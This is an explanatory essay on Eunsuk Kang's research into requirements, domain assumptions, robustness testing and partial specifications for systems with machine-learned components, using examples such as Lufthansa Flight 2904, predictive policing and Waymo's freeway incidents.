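# Eunsuk Kang on requirements and specifications for systems with machine-learned components

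## Stating the requirement and the assumptions it rests on

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, and what it can count on while achieving it. The work matters most where software acts on machinery or on people's lives, because there a program can do everything its designers asked of it and still cause harm. It has become harder since engineers began to build learned components into such systems. A learned component is a part whose behavior comes from training on data, not from written rules, and as a rule nobody can write down in full what it should do. (If someone could list the right answer for every possible photograph, there would be no need to train an image classifier.)

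Eunsuk Kang, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, works on this problem, mostly with co-authors. His profile on Researchr, a site for academic conferences, lists his interests as software design, architecture, modeling, verification, safety and security. In January 2026 SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, named him a recipient of its Early Career Researcher Award. His approach starts from a distinction about thirty years old.

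### The world, the machine and the rule that joins them

The distinction between the world and the machine comes from Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, who presented it in a 1995 conference paper called "The World and the Machine". *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) develops it in detail. The machine is the computer and the program the developers write for it. The world, which he also calls the environment, is the part of reality where people will feel and judge the machine's effects. For a lift controller, the world includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

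The world and the machine interact only through shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. For example, when the controller switches on the lift motor, a single event happens in both the program and the motor switch. A passenger getting tired of waiting and walking away is an event only in the world, so it changes no variable in the program.

A requirement is a condition that should hold in the world, such as "when someone presses the button, the lift comes", and it need not mention the computer. A specification says what the software must do at its interface with the world, so it can refer only to shared phenomena. The argument that meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement depends on facts about how the world behaves whatever the software does. Jackson calls these facts environment assertions in his 1997 paper. The term "domain assumption" comes from another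 1997 paper, by Pamela Zave and Jackson. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces that paper's definitions for students.

The rule that ties the three together is short:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the symbol means that R can be deduced from E and S. Jackson insists on deduction, so every fact about the world that the argument uses must be stated in E, where someone who knows lifts can examine it and object. If the claim were only that R happens to be true whenever E and S are true, it would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check.

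His lift example illustrates the rule. The domain assumptions are that a sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it, and that a rising car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. The specification tells the program to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car then coasts from 8.25 inches below the floor to a quarter of an inch below it, which is what the customer wanted. If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor and passengers trip over the step.

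Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, also ask who controls what. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, and the first requirement is that entries never outnumber payments. The software cannot make anyone pay, and it cannot detect an entry because the turnstile sends no signal for one. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Given these two facts about the hardware, a developer can replace the requirement with one the software can meet, which is to lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, before the next visitor arrives.

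Jackson and Zave point out that no software can guarantee the zoo's second requirement, that people who have paid get in, because a police cordon or a slow queue could keep a paying visitor out. The software can only meet a weaker requirement, that the machine itself will not prevent entry. Requirements about the world are often weakened in this way when they are turned into specifications for a program, and it is better to notice the change while the requirement is still on paper.

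Zave recounts that she and Jackson, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, later condensed the scheme into "A reference model for requirements and specifications" (2000). The rule has stayed the same, and it lets an engineer sort failures into three kinds. The code may violate its specification, a domain assumption may be false, or the deduction may have a gap. Testing a program against its specification can find only the first kind.

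### A self-driving car

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr: Chill, y'all: AI Will Not Devour SE*, apply the scheme to a car. Mary Shaw is Kang's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, and their essay argues that AI will not make software engineering obsolete. The requirement is an acceptably low risk of collision. They do not write out a specification, but Jackson's format suggests one: whenever the camera image shows an object in the car's path, send a steering or braking command within a fixed time. The specification cannot mention collisions, because they happen on the road and not at the interface, where pixels come in and commands go out.

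To get from that specification to the requirement, Kang and Shaw need these domain assumptions:

- The sensors capture the surroundings accurately.
- The mechanical parts work, so that a steering command turns the car.
- The weather is good enough for the camera to return accurate images.
- The driver is attentive and ready to take over if a sensor fails.

If any of these assumptions is false, a collision might follow no matter how thoroughly anyone has tested or verified the software against its specification.

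The items on the list play different roles. Weather is a condition on the first item, since fog can make a camera inaccurate. The driver is a fallback who matters only once a sensor has failed. The argument needs something closer to "the sensors are accurate, or the driver notices that they are not and takes over in time". That is much harder to believe than "the driver is attentive", because an attentive driver may have half a second's warning, or none. Jackson's rule also fits this requirement poorly, because its deduction is all or nothing and "acceptably low risk" is a matter of degree. To derive a probability of collision, an engineer has to add probabilities to the argument, such as how often fog blinds the camera and how often the driver is looking at a phone.

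### Lufthansa Flight 2904

Kang and Shaw's other example is a real accident, in which a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Two people died and 56 were injured. The essay attributes the accident partly to an assumption behind the software for the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft. The assumption was that the plane is on the ground when its wheels turn above a certain speed. It did not hold on the wet runway because the wheels aquaplaned, or slid on a film of water.

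The braking logic in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) is different. The aircraft had three ways to slow down, each with its own condition:

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy its lift | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear strut, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears |
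| Thrust reversers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear strut |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | A wheel speed on both gears above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out |

Releasing the reversers therefore depended on weight alone. The 72-knot wheel speed was an alternative condition for the spoilers. The essay describes the right kind of failure but attributes it to the wrong sensor.

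The aircraft landed in a way that kept its weight off the struts. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose lift close to the ground. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, explains that pilots who expect windshear often approach faster to keep some speed in reserve. If the windshear never comes, the wings keep carrying much of the weight and the aircraft floats above the runway. Flight 2904 arrived about 20 knots fast, with a strong tailwind, and banked to the right against a crosswind. Its right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with only 1,275 metres of runway left. Until then, the pilots had tried the wheel brakes and the reversers, but neither worked. Once both struts took the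 load, the spoilers and reversers deployed as designed, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

In Jackson's terms, let G mean that the aircraft is on the runway, C that both struts carry the required load, and D that the reversers are available. The requirement is that D holds exactly when G does. The specification is that D holds exactly when C does. They are linked by the domain assumption that C holds exactly when G does. That assumption failed for nine seconds while the specification still held.

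The assumption has two halves, which protect against different dangers. The first, "if the struts carry the load, the aircraft is on the runway," keeps the reversers from opening in flight, and it held. The pilot needs the second, "if the aircraft is on the runway, the struts carry the load," in order to stop, and it failed. Requiring load on both struts makes the first half more likely to hold and the second less likely. Kang and Shaw word their assumption like the first half, but aquaplaning, in which wheels on the ground fail to turn, could only break an assumption worded like the second.

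Even "on the runway" is unclear when the aircraft's right wheels are down but its left gear is not yet bearing weight. Jackson warns against building requirements on words that nobody has tied to something observable. He cites the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators took a panel light to mean "valve shut", but it showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. The A320's struts were similarly indirect evidence that the aircraft was on the runway.

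The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes at Warsaw, so none of this makes software the main cause. The crew landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around. The commission also listed the aircraft's design and the manual's limited information about landing distances as factors that affected what the crew did. Aquaplaning weakened the braking once it had begun. Still, the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway in those nine seconds, and the commission calculated that it needed roughly 310 metres more than it had. The comparison is rough, since early braking with so much lift on the wings would have been less effective, but it suggests that the lock-out mattered. The commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would change the specification but not the assumption about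 struts. It would also require a new assumption, that pilots can tell when they have landed, and this crew wrongly believed that both main gears were down.

### How many accidents come from bugs

To support the two examples, Kang and Shaw write that only 3% of software accidents are due to software bugs, and that the rest come from poor understanding of requirements and from usability problems. They credit this finding to *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report of the US National Research Council.

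Kang and Shaw do not say whether the 3% is a share of accidents, deaths or incident reports, and they do not define a software accident or give the period and industries covered. A single disaster with hundreds of victims would barely change a percentage of accidents but would dominate a percentage of deaths. The figure also depends on how each case is classified. Flight 2904 would fall in the 97% because the logic did what its designers intended, yet one analyst would attribute the accident to requirements and another to pilot error. The figure fits the argument that code is seldom the weak point, but it is too loosely described to use as a rate. It also predates the wide use of learned components, whose failures are harder to classify. When a trained model misses a pedestrian, there may be no faulty line of code, and the engineers may have understood the requirement correctly.

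### Assumptions that arrive with the data

Kang and Shaw point out that AI adds to the domain assumptions because it relies on data. Their example is data drift, a change in the data after training. If a learned component detects pedestrians for the self-driving car, the argument that the car is safe also depends on the training images being correctly labeled and resembling the streets where the car will drive. That resemblance has to last as new kinds of scooter and new road markings appear, and through the first winter in a city that gets snow. Kang and Shaw also note that training data can be incorrect, inconsistent, ambiguous, biased or even malicious, and that incidental details, such as the background of a picture, can obscure what matters.

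Jackson's paper anticipated the problem of drift. He requires the domain assumptions to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and he warns that predictions about traffic patterns and human habits are especially likely to go wrong. Sometimes the system itself causes the change, which creates a feedback loop. With a learned component, the assumption gets into the system differently. The engineer who wrote the lift controller had to know how far the car coasts and could put the number in a document for others to dispute. A detector can depend on the assumption that pedestrians look like those in its training photographs without anyone having written it down. Unless someone does, domain experts have no written assumption to reject.

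Retraining on newer data is the obvious remedy for drift, but Kang and Shaw observe that nothing guarantees a retrained large language model will keep its earlier behavior. An engineer who retrains a component because an assumption about the world no longer holds may therefore have to recheck the whole component.

### Whether AI can find the assumptions

Someone has to list the domain assumptions, and Kang and Shaw argue that this depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers and stakeholders have but have never written down. Customers often cannot explain what they want from a product until they have used it. At NASA, engineers pass important knowledge to one another informally. Before the Chernobyl disaster, important details of the reactor's design never properly reached its operators. Kang and Shaw conclude that finding requirements and assumptions, and validating them with the people concerned,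 is unlikely ever to be fully automated. They do expect language models to help, and they mention research on turning prose into formal specifications, checking requirements for consistency and spotting missing ones.

The argument has two parts, one about access to knowledge and one about authority. The first is that a model cannot have learned from files what nobody recorded in them. But a human analyst new to the project starts with the same handicap and overcomes it by asking questions, watching people work and showing them prototypes. The essay does not show that an AI agent could not do the same, and an agent that writes software cheaply can give customers a working prototype early, which helps them find out what they want. The Chernobyl example also counts against human analysts, since the people who failed to pass the knowledge on were human. The second part is that someone with a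 stake in the system has to agree that a requirement is the right one and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Better models do not remove that step. This is a reason to keep people in the decision, but it leaves open how much of the work before the decision a machine can do.

Recent evidence supports the premise more than the forecast. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a systematic mapping study of the research literature, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge, but it did not test AI systems. The essay dates from September 2024, and AI agents have become far more capable since, so its remark that language models cannot "currently" carry out validation has little bearing on the end of 2026. A fair test would give human analysts and AI agents the same stakeholders and the same project, then count the domain assumptions each missed that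 later mattered. Neither the essay nor the mapping study makes this comparison, so the forecast remains plausible for the authority strand and untested for the rest.

Kang returned to the subject on 12 April 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, in a half-hour keynote at a workshop on requirements engineering for AI-powered software. The program of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) lists the talk as "The World, the Machine, and the LLM", with a subtitle about the role of requirements engineering in AI-driven development. The listing has no abstract, and it is unclear from the title whether he has revised the forecast. Afterwards he joined three other researchers for an hour-long panel on the question "Is Requirements Engineering the New Software Engineering?"

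## Testing how far the environment can change

Engineers who have written down their domain assumptions still need to know what happens if an assumption is false. In *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, a talk on security, Kang (2023) asked, "What if our assumptions turn out to be wrong/broken?" His group has studied two ways this can happen. The system may change the world until an assumption that was true at launch becomes false. The world may also differ from what the engineers assumed, for example because an operator presses buttons in the wrong order or a car steers less sharply than it did in the simulator.

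### When the system changes the world

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the world that supplies its later inputs. The main example in *Requirements Engineering for Feedback Loops in Software-Intensive Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kang and Meira-Góes, is software that decides where police should patrol. A model trained on past arrests sends more officers to neighborhoods with many arrests. The extra officers make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the next round of training data. The software relies on the domain assumption that arrest records show where crime happens, but its own decisions undermine that assumption because the records increasingly show where the officers were.

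Most testing tools represent the environment at a single point in time, so they miss effects that take years to build up. Kang and Meira-Góes propose that developers identify the people the system could harm before testing begins. Interviewing those people may not be enough, since they cannot always foresee slow harms either, so the paper recommends also consulting experts such as sociologists or psychologists.

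The next step is to model the loop. Kang and Meira-Góes suggest a causal loop diagram, a drawing in which arrows connect quantities that affect one another. An arrow is positive if the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and negative if it moves the opposite way. Their policing diagram has five arrows:

- Arrests to patrols, positive: the software sends more officers where arrests have been high.
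- Patrols to arrests, positive: more officers make more arrests.
- Arrests to businesses, negative: owners avoid a neighborhood that seems dangerous.
- Businesses to economic activity, positive.
- Economic activity to arrests, negative: hardship leads to more crime, and so to more arrests.

These arrows form two loops. In one, more arrests lead to more patrols, which lead to still more arrests. In the other, more arrests reduce the number of businesses, which reduces economic activity, which raises arrests again. Each negative arrow reverses the direction of a change, and two reversals cancel out. A loop therefore amplifies a change if it has an even number of negative arrows, including zero, and dampens it if the number is odd.

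The software determines only how arrests affect patrols. If a city switched off the algorithm and kept its patrols constant, the first loop would break, but the economic loop would continue.

The signs on the arrows do not show how strong a loop is. Suppose 10 extra arrests bring enough patrols to cause 5 more, which cause 2.5 more, and so on. The total levels off, approaching 20. If 10 extra arrests caused 11 more, the growth would continue until something else stopped it, yet the diagram would look the same. The diagram also includes only the arrows somebody thought to draw. Kang and Meira-Góes call theirs hypothetical, and it leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, more patrols lead to less crime, then fewer arrests, then fewer patrols. This loop, which has one negative arrow, would work against the other two, and the diagram would not show which effect was stronger.

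A runtime monitor can compare the system's inputs and outputs with what the developers expected. A lender might find, for example, that it is refusing a growing share of applicants from one ethnic group. If an investigation traces this to a feedback loop, the operators can hand the decisions to people, retrain the model on data without the bias, or shut the service down. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test any of these steps.

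### Simulating the loop with FairSense

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the modeling step with a tool that simulates a feedback loop before the system is deployed. The tool looks for unfairness that develops over time, even when the first decisions are fair. Kang and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Christian Kästner are among the paper's coauthors.

In the loan example, a model predicts whether each applicant will repay, and the bank approves or refuses the loan. A rule supplied by the developer then changes people's credit scores by partly random amounts, and the next round of decisions uses the new scores. One measure of unfairness is the gap in approval rates between two groups:

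|P(approved | group a) − P(approved | group b)|

FairSense records how far the gap rises above its starting value during a run. It repeats the run for each combination of settings until the 95% margin of error for the average rise is below 5% of that average. Some settings are design choices, such as the bank's lending policy. Others are facts about the world that the developer is unsure of, such as how many points a borrower loses after a default. FairSense then fits a regression that predicts the unfairness from individual settings and pairs of settings, and ranks these settings and pairs by how much of the variation each explains.

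| Case study | Combinations simulated | Average unfairness over the simulation | Most influential factor | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan lending | 768 | Rose by 3.2% | Lending policy | 77% |
| Opioid risk scoring | 168 | 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 0.74% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

Each case has its own measure of unfairness, so the figures in the third column are not comparable across rows.

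The most surprising result is from the loan example, where a policy that maximized the bank's profit was fairer in the long run than one that aimed for equal opportunity (approving the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group). This is likely because lending more freely to a lower-scoring group also leads to more defaults in that group, and each default lowers a score further. Kang and colleagues note that an earlier mathematical analysis of the same loan data reached the same conclusion.

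In the policing study, the team held the prediction model and the number of hotspots fixed and varied only facts about the world. The study therefore shows which uncertainty matters most but does not compare designs. The team's suggestion that a department send some officers outside the hotspots is an inference from the ranking of uncertainties.

Simulating every combination can be slow: the policing study took about 119 hours. FairSense can instead simulate a sample in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For loans, this reduced the number of combinations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and it produced a similar ranking.

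The main weakness is that the model of the environment may be wrong. Kang and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real lending, prescribing or policing, and they point out that deploying every version of a system on real people would be ethically questionable. The loan regression explains 97% of the variation among simulations, but this does not show that the simulations resemble real lending.

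They reply that the model need not be exact, since a developer can enter an uncertain quantity as a range and see whether it matters. This is a good answer when the developer knows the quantity exists, although the ranking depends on how wide a range the developer chose. It does not help when the model omits a causal link. For example, the policing simulation generates its crimes in advance, so patrols affect which crimes the police discover but not how many crimes people commit. More runs therefore cannot show whether deterrence would weaken the feedback loop.

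### How much deviation a design can take

Kang's work on environments that differ from the assumed one began with ordinary software. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) start from the usual verification question of whether a machine M satisfies a property P in an environment E. They then ask how much more the environment could do before P fails. They define a deviation as a sequence of actions that the machine permits but the expected environment would never produce, and the machine's robustness as the largest set of deviations under which P still holds.

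Their example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode, which uses roughly 100 times the current. In X-ray mode, a device called a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam. The design is safe if the operator selects a mode, confirms it and then fires the beam, as expected.

Suppose the operator selects X-ray by mistake, presses "up" to go back, selects the electron beam, confirms and fires. If the machine is still switching modes when the operator fires, the spreader has already moved away and the patient receives the X-ray beam at full strength. In a redesign, the fire button works only after the switch is complete. The analysis compares the two designs and lists the operator mistakes, including this one, under which the new design stays safe and the old one does not. This list is more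 useful to a designer than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because few designs are safe against everything an operator might do.

Later papers made the idea more practical. Checking every possible set of deviations takes too long because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the environment. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) compute the largest safe set without enumerating them all. *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, a project page from Kang's research group, CMU SODA, describes a companion technique called robustification, which modifies a design so that it withstands more deviations.

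### Small deviations that break a learned controller

These methods treat behavior as a sequence of separate actions, which suits button presses and messages better than the motion of a car. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, extend the idea to machines controlled by a learned component. Reinforcement learning trains this controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so it may fail where the real machine behaves differently from the simulated one.

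The team writes requirements in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. It has operators like "always" and "eventually", and each can carry a time limit, as in "the car stops within the next three seconds". For a small simulated car driving between two boundaries, the requirement is:

□(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂)

The square means "always", y is the car's sideways position, v is its speed, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits.

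A formula in this logic also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a single run satisfies or violates it. (The robustness of a design, by contrast, is a set of deviations.) Suppose the position limit is 1 and the speed limit is 2. If the car stays within 0.7 of the center and its speed peaks at 1.9, the margins are 0.3 and 0.1, and the robustness value is the smaller one, 0.1. If the speed instead peaks at 2.2, the value is −0.2, which is negative because the run broke the requirement.

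The controller's tolerance is the largest set of deviations under which every possible run has a value of at least zero. This standard is strict because a single bad run rules out a deviation, however unlikely that run is. The team leaves a probabilistic version to future work. Nobody can compute the full set for a neural network in a complicated simulator, so Zhang and colleagues look for counterexamples instead, especially ones with small deviations, which they consider more likely in practice.

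Their method uses two nested searches. The outer search selects a deviation, such as a weaker response to steering commands. The inner search runs the simulator repeatedly under that deviation to look for the run with the lowest robustness value. If that value is negative, the system has violated the requirement, and the outer search looks for a smaller deviation that also causes a violation.

The outer search can get stuck when two deviations look equally promising, so the team added a similarity score that compares the car's worst run under each deviation with its worst run under normal conditions. In one example, two deviations of similar size had almost the same robustness values, 0.130 and 0.125, but similarity scores of 0.900 and 0.995. The search favors the deviation with the lower score, because the car's behavior has already begun to change under that deviation.

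The team tested the method on six simulated systems and compared it with existing tools, which handle the size of the deviation and the robustness value in a single search. Every method had a budget of 10,000 simulations per run and three runs per system. The table gives the smallest deviation that each method found to break the requirement, so lower is better:

| System | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
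|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular track | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search did better wherever a comparison was possible, though the difference was tiny for the water tank. The hint helped in four systems and hurt in two.

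In the lunar lander row, the single search found no violations, while the two-layer search found 74, some of them very close to normal conditions. An engineer who had used only the single search might have called the controller tolerant. Finding no violations therefore proves very little, although finding one does prove that the controller fails in the simulator.

I would also question the premise that small deviations are more likely than large ones. It is reasonable for wear or slightly wrong measurements, but rain can sharply cut a road's grip within minutes, and a moderate loss of grip is not always more common than a large one. As with FairSense, someone has to choose which quantities may vary. The cruise-control test varies the car's mass and how sharply the vehicle ahead speeds up or brakes, so it cannot reveal a failure caused by fog.

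CMU SODA's *Publications*, which runs to 2025, lists no paper that replaces this analysis. In the closest successor, a 2025 paper, Hammer and colleagues study deviations in a system's own components rather than in its environment.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) doubt that engineers can model some environments well enough in advance. They write that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. A model that allows for every conceivable behavior does not solve the problem, because it produces too many false alarms.

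They propose that engineers derive assumptions that guarantee the requirement and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. If the requirement is to keep a minimum distance from other objects, the car might monitor the speeds of nearby vehicles and an estimate of each driver's intentions. When an assumption fails, the car gets a warning that its safety argument no longer applies, ideally with an explanation that a human operator can understand. Engineers would like to assume as little as possible, but they may have to assume more to get something a sensor can check.

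Monitoring fits well with Kang's approach. Tolerance analysis estimates before deployment how far conditions can drift, and a monitor can then check whether they have drifted that far. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the violations they find to build one. Engineers still need a model to show that the assumptions are sufficient. A monitor also depends on its sensors. On Lufthansa Flight 2904, a monitor for the assumption about the landing-gear struts would have needed a separate way to tell that the aircraft was on the runway. Seshia and colleagues reported success only in simple cases and said that practical use needed more research.

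### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell a failed domain assumption from a software fault. I am applying Kang's terms to the case; his papers above do not discuss it.

Waymo withdrew its driverless taxis from freeways across the United States in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

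The Washington Times (2026) reports that, in earlier incidents, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix six times in April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the company updated the software to keep cars out of such zones.

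If the requirement is that the cars stay out of closed lanes, an obvious domain assumption is that road crews mark closures with signs or cones. That assumption held in April and May. Crews had marked the closures, but the cars drove past the markings.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Wrong priorities would be a fault in the specification or the code, not a false assumption about the world. A recognition failure could involve a false assumption that the training data resembled the closures the cars would meet, or the detector may not have been good enough at recognizing even closures it had seen many times. The filing does not specify which, and Potter gives no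 technical cause for the November incidents.

The police incident is a better candidate. A rule that lets a car overtake slower vehicles when there is room relies on the assumption that those vehicles are not blocking the road on purpose. That assumption is false during a traffic break. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software relied on a similar assumption.

A runtime monitor might have helped with the construction zones, but not if it used the same detector that missed them. Claims Journal describes the zones in the earlier incidents as planned in advance, so a car could also have checked the road authority's schedule of closures. That check would miss emergency closures and closures that crews had moved.

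Waymo reduced the range of conditions its cars have to handle by leaving the freeways. To return to freeways in California, it must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. Engineers can build tests for the first two, but "other roadway hazards" is open-ended, and a simulation can include only the hazards somebody has thought of.

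## Writing a partial specification for a learned component

Tolerance analysis and runtime monitoring both start from a written specification, but learned components rarely come with one. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) attribute much of the difficulty of building systems from trained models to this lack of specifications. A traditional specification determines, for any input, whether the output is correct.

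### Taxes and captions

Kästner and colleagues compare two programs. The first prepares a tax return by calculating taxable income, then calculating deductions, then generating the text of the return. The tax rules determine the right answer at every step, so a single wrong result for a valid input is a bug. Nobody would accept a program that got the return right for only 98% of taxpayers.

The second program writes captions for photographs. Its developers have examples of good captions but no rule for what makes a caption good. The program comes from a research competition in which people rated the captions, and two judges could reasonably disagree. An occasional bad caption does not show that the program is broken. According to the paper, developers would be happy with 30% of answers right for some hard problems, while for others 99% is "okay but not great".

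The three researchers acknowledge that ordinary software rarely has a textbook specification either. Most documentation is informal, and much of it is missing. But two programmers who disagree about a tax deduction could in principle settle the matter by writing the specification when needed, which they could not do for captions.

The contrast between taxes and captions leaves out pedestrian detection, a middle case and the one that matters most for a car. Most people shown a photograph would agree on whether it contains a pedestrian, so they can mark a detector's answers right or wrong. But they cannot write a rule that gives the answer for every possible image without someone looking, and no one expects a detector to be right every time.

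### Data as the specification

One reply is that the specification does exist, in the data. Kästner himself partly accepts this. In his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), he allows that examples of inputs and outputs could count as partial or implicit specifications, and that the trained model could count as a specification derived from data. On this view, training resembles requirements engineering, because a learning algorithm generalizes from examples much as a requirements engineer generalizes from interviews, and someone then has to check whether the result suits the people who need it. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also describes the model as a learned specification.

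If a model serves as its own specification, it can never violate it, so a tester has nothing to check. Training examples are more useful, but Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why they are a poor substitute for a specification. A training set covers only the inputs in it, while a specification can cover infinitely many. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. Checking a model against its own training data is also close to circular. A separate test set removes the circularity but can have the same gaps.

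Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what a missing specification costs under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars that assumes complete safety requirements for each software component. They counted how many of its recommended methods an engineer could still apply, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
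|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Nearly all the testing methods would therefore still apply to a neural network that had a specification, which is a good reason to write down as much of the specification as possible.

The stronger reply is that engineers can still specify some properties of a learned component. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, proposes spelling out the concepts that make up "pedestrian" and using them to find gaps in the dataset and the model. If those concepts included wheelchair users, an engineer could notice that the training images had none. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a sample requirement for a pedestrian detector. When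 the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies that guidance to a whole system. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and detects pedestrians on country roads. A radar detects an object, and a trained model determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A further check flags images unlike the training data. The team wrote safety requirements for the system, performance and robustness requirements for the model, and separate requirements for the data. The model has to detect people who are standing still, and SMIRK must not brake for a traffic cone. Reviewers from the automotive industry inspected the two main documents line by line, and the finished safety case contains 34 kinds of evidence. The team warns that nobody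 should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The SMIRK team wrote a partial specification for its pedestrian detector, and an engineer can test the detector against it, so "no specification" is too strong a description. But a condition about pedestrians near a crossing describes the world, while the detector receives only pixels. Testing the condition requires labeled images or a simulator that records where it put the pedestrian. A car on a real road has neither, so a runtime monitor cannot check the condition directly.

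Writing down more properties does not always help either. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested language models on 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some requirements out of the instructions. The models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and their performance on them was more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions.

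### Fit for what purpose?

Kang and Shaw respond to the gap by suggesting that engineers ask whether software is fit for its intended purpose and keep strict correctness for the cases that need it. How much evidence a system needs depends on how bad a failure would be and how closely people supervise the software. Formal specification and proof are worth the effort when failures are serious and supervision is light. Kang and Shaw consider the error rate of generative AI tolerable for tasks where failures are minor and someone checks the results, such as answering common customer questions with a human operator on standby.

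Kang and Shaw propose replacing a single complete specification with "credentials", the best information available about a component at a given time. Engineers expect credentials to be incomplete and to change. For a pedestrian detector, they might include its miss rate at night, the cities its training images came from, a proof that it always answers within 50 milliseconds, and last month's incident reports. Kang and Shaw compare credentials to the safety cases that regulators already accept, which combine tests, proofs and human judgment. They also mention the spare strength that civil engineers add to a design because materials vary.

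They add that the purpose itself may be wrong. A model that reproduces past human decisions could fit its data very well and still be unacceptable because those decisions were discriminatory.

The proposal is weakest for systems like a driverless taxi. Kang and Shaw recommend formal proof for such systems, because a missed pedestrian could be fatal and nobody is at the wheel. But Kang, Kästner and Apel explain in a 2021 paper why nobody can write the full specification that such a proof would need. Engineers can add supervision, prove things about the software around the detector, or rely on a partial specification backed by statistics. They can record the results as credentials, but Kang and Shaw offer no rule for deciding when the collected credentials are good enough, and a proof about response time does not make up for missing too many pedestrians at night.

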